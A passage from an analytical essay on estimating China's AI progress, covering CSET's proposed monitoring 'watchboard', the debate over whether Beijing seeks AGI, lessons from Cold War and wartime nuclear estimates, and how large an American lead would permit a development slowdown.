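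Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) argue in *Wuhan's AI Development* that DeepSeek's sudden fame showed that Washington and its partners "lack a reliable system" for following Chinese AI. They work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and Hannas was previously the CIA's senior expert on Chinese open sources. They have an interest in the claim because they have asked for such a system for years, but it is largely right about research and unreleased models. It is less true of released models now that CAISI tests the important ones. DeepSeek had also been openly publishing models and papers for more than a year before most Western officials noticed.

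Three years earlier, CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) had proposed a "watchboard", a database of Chinese researchers and institutions that software would search regularly for 100 to 200 key terms in Chinese and English. It would alert analysts to signs such as unusual purchases, concentrations of computing power, or leading researchers who drop out of sight. Hannas and colleagues thought eleven people could run it. By their account, China has monitored American science this way since 1958 and employs about 100,000 people to do it.

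They reported one success and one failure from their trials. The success was Xiamen University, which another researcher had removed from a list of places working on general AI. Their searches found a new AI institute there, with research on related subjects and many papers co-written with Chinese technology companies. They concluded that the university was moving back towards general AI, though they found no major programme. It is hard to know what this proves, because they did not check how many other large Chinese universities would have shown the same signs.

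They missed the rise of Wuhan as an AI centre although they already had some of the evidence. While compiling state grants for brain-related AI research, they found one of $10.2 million to a professor in Wuhan. The average grant in 2018 was about $118,000, so they left the Wuhan grant out of their totals as an outlier. Software could have flagged it, but a person would still have had to ask what it was for.

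Hannas and colleagues also argue that good monitoring would prevent overreaction, and cite the missile gap as a warning. Their list of indicators might not do so, because it counts both public statements of intent and the disappearance of researchers or lines of research as signs of progress. Analysts who treat both statements and silence as evidence of a programme will always find some, as Team B did with Soviet submarine detection. To avoid this, they would need to estimate how often each sign appears where there is no programme, and also look for signs of failure, such as cancelled projects or researchers leaving.

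### Economic use or general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. In April 2026 Chan told a House committee that Chinese policymakers are trying to spread AI through factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, not to achieve AGI. The CSET analysts wrote in 2025 that China and the United States are racing to build AGI, and that it is a goal of the Chinese government as well as of companies such as DeepSeek.

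Both sides cite the 2017 plan. Chan emphasises its industrial applications, along with a later programme called "AI Plus" and a $138 billion state investment fund for which robotics is a key target. The CSET analysts emphasise the plan's aim of a "first-mover advantage" and its passages on general AI. They also point to an AI platform that a state research institute, Huawei and a development zone announced for Wuhan in 2021, and to a 2025 guide from China's main science fund that includes a section on AGI research.

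Part of the dispute may be about translation. The Chinese term usually translated as AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, literally means "general-purpose artificial intelligence". For their 2022 report, the CSET analysts examined hundreds of Chinese documents and concluded that the term referred to more broadly capable AI, which might or might not reach human level, so they preferred to avoid "AGI". In 2025 Hannas and colleagues translated the same phrase as AGI and defined AGI by human performance. If the earlier reading was right, an institute with the phrase in its name is not necessarily racing to build human-level AI.

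The size of the Wuhan project also raises doubts. The computing centre that hosts its main model had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024. That equals about 400 H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, and a centre of that size would have needed almost ten months for the final training run of DeepSeek's V3. The CSET analysts could answer that the Wuhan researchers are trying another route, in which AI learns from a real or simulated city and needs less data. They may be right, but then we can infer little about the project's ambition from its modest computing power.

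Chan's evidence has a different weakness. He explains that Chinese companies focus on efficiency and adoption partly because they lack chips and money, but a government that badly wanted AGI and could not get the chips might support the same things. He compares Beijing's effort to make its own chips to the Manhattan Project, and those chips would help with either AGI or adoption. He also concedes that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI.

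An invented example shows why most of this evidence should change an estimate only slightly. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Beijing is racing for AGI. She also thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the science fund would publish a guide to AGI research if Beijing were racing, and a 60 percent chance if it only wanted useful software. Seeing the guide raises her estimate to 60 percent. Now suppose that Beijing instead orders its leading companies to pool their chips for a single training run. If she thinks such an order has a 30 percent chance in a race and a 2 percent chance otherwise, it raises her estimate from 50 to 94 percent.

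On the public evidence, Chan is probably right about the central government's present priorities, while the CSET analysts have shown that some state-funded institutes are pursuing general AI. Neither claim applies to China as a whole, so an estimate should say whose aim it describes. It should also give a date, because Xi could change his mind much faster than China could build new chip factories.

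### Do the old practices suit software?

The dispute over aims is a good argument for the usual practice of estimating inputs, performance and intentions separately. A chip count does not reveal what Beijing wants, and a speech by Xi does not show how well a model works. An estimate that followed the practice might read like this, with invented figures:

> There is an 80 percent chance that China's best released model is four to eight months behind the best released American one on long programming tasks. There is a 15 percent chance that a Chinese organisation has an unreleased model at least three months ahead of China's best released model. We have low confidence in the second figure because we have no source inside the main companies. The State Department puts the second figure at 35 percent.

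Critics can fairly object that AI models are not much like missiles, because a missile force grows one missile at a time, while anyone with a model's files can copy them in hours. The number of copies therefore means little, but production capacity still matters because the number that can run at once depends on chips. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes and needs about eight H100s, so 80,000 H100s could run 10,000 copies.

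Theft is harder to account for. A country that stole a leading model could close a six-month gap in a day, and no estimate based on its chips or researchers would have predicted it. CNAS (2026) recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI technology if China gets it first, so American planners evidently take the possibility seriously. Estimators would have to state the probability of theft separately, as they should have done with the probability that Moscow would exceed the SALT limits.

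AI also changes too quickly for annual assessments to stay current. A Soviet silo took a year and a half to build, whereas the agencies' March 2026 assessment was out of date by July, when both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were available. This is a reason to revise estimates more often. In 1961, the agencies cut their estimate of Soviet missiles within weeks of seeing new photographs, and testing a released model takes no longer. Estimates could also include an expiry date.

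A model's capability depends on the instructions, tools and computing time its users give it. The range of the Backfire bomber similarly depended on its flight plan. Analysts could list the sensible flight plans and state which one an estimate assumed, but testers can't list every way to use a model, because users keep finding new ways to improve an old model's performance. A test result is best reported as the minimum the model can do with the set-up the testers tried.

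AI developers may not know what their own models can do, whereas Soviet engineers knew from test flights roughly how accurate their missiles were. In one of ChinaTalk's scenarios, outside security experts discover only after release that a Chinese model can find unknown software flaws. Even a perfect spy in the company could not have reported this beforehand. This uncertainty justifies wider ranges and lower confidence in estimates, and it makes independent testing more valuable. Foreign analysts can learn as much about an open-weight model as its maker, which was never possible with a Soviet missile.

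### The German bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a new type of extremely powerful bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on it. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission the previous winter, Germany had stopped selling uranium from occupied Czechoslovakia, and it still had some of the world's best physicists. This showed that Germany could start a bomb programme. But by mid-1942 German officials had decided against an industrial effort to build a bomb during the war, and their physicists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

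There was some evidence of this. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who had left Germany for Britain, checked lists of German university lectures early in the war and found most physicists teaching their usual subjects. By early 1944 British intelligence believed that Germany had no large-scale programme. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, wanted stronger proof, and an American mission found much of it in captured papers in Strasbourg in November 1944.

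The overestimate led to deaths and cost money. In February 1944 Norwegian saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water for the German reactor experiments, killing 14 Norwegian civilians. Fear of Germany was also the main reason many scientists joined an American project that cost about $2 billion. The project continued after they learned that Germany had no bomb. Joseph Rotblat left at the end of 1944, but almost no one else did.

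The decision to build the bomb may still have been reasonable. If there was even a 10 percent chance that Hitler would have the only atomic bomb, the United States had a strong reason to guard against it. But a government can guard against a 10 percent danger without calling it probable. If it keeps track of the odds, it can reconsider when they fall to 1 percent.

American intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake in July 1949, when they gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb. The Soviet Union tested one the following month. The surprise added to the pressure for a hydrogen bomb, which President Truman approved in January 1950.

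### How large a lead is enough?

Estimates of the American lead over China in AI now affect a similar decision, whether American companies should slow development. If the estimates are too low, the companies may refuse to slow down even though they could do so without losing the lead, and they would lose time they could have spent making their models safe. If the estimates are too high, Chinese developers could pull ahead during a slowdown, as Amodei warned.

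Politicians have been no clearer about the lead they want than the people Qian questioned in Washington. AEI reports that John Moolenaar, chairman of the committee that heard Chan, said keeping a "decisive lead" was essential. Qian argues that the demand is partly psychological, because people who fear losing to China will always want a larger lead. She thinks they mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and Chinese resources for usable capabilities. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but that cannot make up for its lack of chips. People also cite a few famous researchers who returned to China, but 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025.

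Her criticism is sound, but she relies on tests of released models, which cannot rule out a better unreleased one. She also describes China as "nowhere close to catching up" on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch put the average lag of open models behind closed ones at four months, which someone else could call close.

A decision about slowing down needs the chance that the lead is longer than the slowdown would use up. Suppose analysts think the lead is as likely to be above six months as below, with a 10 percent chance that it is under three months and a 10 percent chance that it is over ten. If American companies work at half speed while Chinese companies continue as before, the lead shrinks by half a month every month:

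| Length of slowdown | Lead used up | Chance that China overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 10% |
| 12 months | 6 months | 50% |
| 20 months | 10 months | 90% |

Officials who saw only "six months" might think an eleven-month slowdown was safe. With the table, they can decide how much risk to accept and see how much they would gain from a better estimate.

The calculation assumes that Chinese developers would keep up their speed. If much of their progress comes from distilling American models, they would have less to learn from during an American slowdown. They would then slow down too, and the lead would last longer than the table's estimate. The lead would be shorter if they have a secret model or could steal an American one.
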